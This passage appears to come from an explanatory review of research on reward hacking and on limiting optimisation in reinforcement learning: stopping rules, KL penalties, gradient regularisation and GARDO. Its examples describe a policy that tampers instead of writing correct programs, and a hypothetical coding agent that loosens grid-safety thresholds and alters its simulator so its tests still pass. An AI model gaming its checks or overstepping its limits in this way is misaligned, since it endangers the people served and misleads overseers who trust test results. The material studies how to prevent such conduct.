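Karwowski and colleagues (2023) use geometry to answer this question in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of its answers, and a reward as an arrow in the same space. For tasks with many steps, the coordinates are the policy's occupancy measure. According to a post introducing the paper, the policy can be recovered from this measure if the measure covers actions as well as states and the policy visits every state. Expected reward is linear in these coordinates, so a small step increases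 it whenever the angle between the step and the reward's arrow is less than 90°.

At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy reward's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, both rewards rise. But probabilities can't fall below zero, so the policy eventually hits a boundary and has to turn. The new direction still increases the proxy reward, but it may be more than 90° from the true reward's direction, in which case the true reward starts to fall.

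This happens in the three-answer example if tampering is worth 0.5 points instead of −2. The angle between the true and proxy rewards is then 60°, after subtracting each reward's average (which doesn't affect which policy is better). The proxy rises fastest when tampering replaces unfinished programs. This continues until no unfinished programs are left, with 39% correct programs and 61% tampering, and the true reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70. After that, the proxy can only rise if tampering replaces correct programs, and the true reward falls to 0.50.

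The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. If the next step makes an angle α with the proxy reward, it makes an angle of at most α + θ with the true reward. Training is safe while α + θ is below 90°, and the rule stops it when the sum reaches 90°. In the modified example, α is 0° at first and 60° along the boundary, so with θ = 60° the rule stops training at the peak.

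To give that guarantee, the rule must be safe for *every* true reward within the angle θ, so it can stop training too early. If the proxy had been correct and the developer had still assumed θ = 60°, training would have stopped at a reward of 1.61 instead of 2. In the original example, where tampering is worth −2, the angle is 131° and the rule doesn't allow training to begin. The developer keeps the base policy's 0.37, although a KL penalty could have reached 0.54. With this method, the developer chooses θ instead of a penalty strength, and a bound on θ is itself a claim about the true reward. The method suits cases where the developer can defend such a bound, perhaps from a sample of careful ratings.

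### When a capable optimiser needs a limit

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that better reward design won't eventually remove the need to limit optimisation by sufficiently capable agents. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the best policy for a fixed proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about.

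Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is the value of the best policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value when a highly capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward. This is usually much lower, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

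In one example, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because random changes to the software would be unlikely to achieve both.

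The main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain to keep performance above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × [v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is the value from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The attainability a is the highest of these averages.

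A simple case shows why both factors matter. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent finds out which, but the designer has to write the reward before anyone knows. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the agent should reach a safe outcome half the time, the reward must contain about 4 bits of information for each group. That makes about 4,000 bits, even though the agent will use only the 4 bits about one group.

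With a billion groups, the same calculation gives 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot of human feedback but not unimaginable. Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger amounts. In the coding example, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, so specifying one could take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem implies terabytes for each safe outcome only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They may well be, since most random records would be meaningless noise, but one short rule could exclude much of that noise at once.

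The theorem doesn't allow such a rule, because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad therefore reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The required information is just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Human preferences have much more structure than that, and reward models do generalise to new answers, if imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work, although their conclusion depends heavily on it.

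Another assumption is that people's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives a reason to doubt this, although the passage is about the present state of the world. People need oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it, and human activity has shaped much of the rest of the world. The state of the world is therefore evidence about what people want.

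Today's language models also don't fit the theorem's assumptions about the agent. Developers stop training them early and then freeze them, so the models don't search for the best policy under an explicit reward while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the models could behave as if they did. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want after deployment, which the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a fixed proxy. The result is best read as a warning about optimising a fixed outcome-based reward almost without limit, not as a forecast for current systems.

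Their other main result, which is more hopeful, concerns a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than those policies. The resulting agent is both safe and useful, since the safety threshold is no higher than the value of those policies. The only substantial condition is that some of these policies are actually better than others.

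The covariance formula explains why this works. A very strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the true reward improves if its covariance with the proxy is positive there. A proxy with very little information about the true reward can meet that condition. But the theorem doesn't show whether a developer's existing proxy will meet it, how large the gain will be, or how strong the penalty should be.

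### Making caution cheaper

If strong penalties cost too much performance, developers can try to direct them at the behaviour most likely to be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. A judge may give a high score to a wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets, and a lower score to nearly the same answer without it. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

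expected proxy reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

where the gradient shows how the expected proxy reward changes with the network's parameters, and γ is the penalty strength. This favours regions where small parameter changes make little difference. In practice, the software computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

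The researchers tuned the strength of each method, then compared the methods on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT‑4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates by model size.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
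| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

On the school maths problems, the KL penalty hurt performance when the reward was reliable, but gradient regularisation did not. With the rule-based check, the smaller model reached 56.2% with gradient regularisation and 52.1% without any penalty. With the language-model judge, the larger model reached 67.8% with gradient regularisation, about 12 points more than with the KL penalty. All of these models are small, and tuning γ still requires some substitute for the true reward.

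The theory assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar answers, and its proof covers continuous actions, not text. The method also doesn't distinguish a correct policy from one that exploits a broad, flat error. In the three-answer example, the gradient is zero both for a policy that always tampers and for one that always writes the correct program. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could cause reward hacking in such cases, though they did not observe this.

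They also tested a simpler change, resetting the base policy to the current policy at intervals. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, though, two rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the same optimum as one round at β = 0.25, which in the three-answer example tampers 58% of the time. Lowering β did not match resets in their experiments, so they attribute the gain to how training proceeds between resets. Because each reset moves the point from which the KL penalty measures drift, a developer can't rely on the penalty to limit total drift.

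He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 using resets and a KL penalty applied only to the roughly 10% of samples where the proxy reward looked least trustworthy. GARDO calculates an uncertainty score for each image by taking its rank in the batch under the proxy and subtracting its average rank under two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 25% on the others scores 0.70. GARDO also gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

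One proxy measured whether the image contained the requested text, and the other measured whether it showed the right objects in the right arrangement. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training, measured quality.

| Proxy and training | Proxy reward | Quality (HPSv3) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
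| Text, KL penalty on all samples | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Objects, before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Objects, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Objects, KL penalty on all samples | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Objects, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

On the text task, GARDO achieved the full gain in proxy reward without losing quality. On the object task, it matched unpenalised training on the proxy, but quality fell below its starting level, whereas the ordinary KL penalty improved quality. GARDO therefore greatly reduced the trade-off between proxy reward and quality but did not remove it. Extending training on the text task from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the proxy reward to 0.96 but lowered quality to 9.51, which suggests that the developer still has to decide when to stop.

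Like an ensemble, the gate fails if its two extra reward models overrate the same images as the proxy. He and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its dependence on these models. They used two small, existing models that need almost no compute to run on images, and they leave open whether the compute would be manageable for video.
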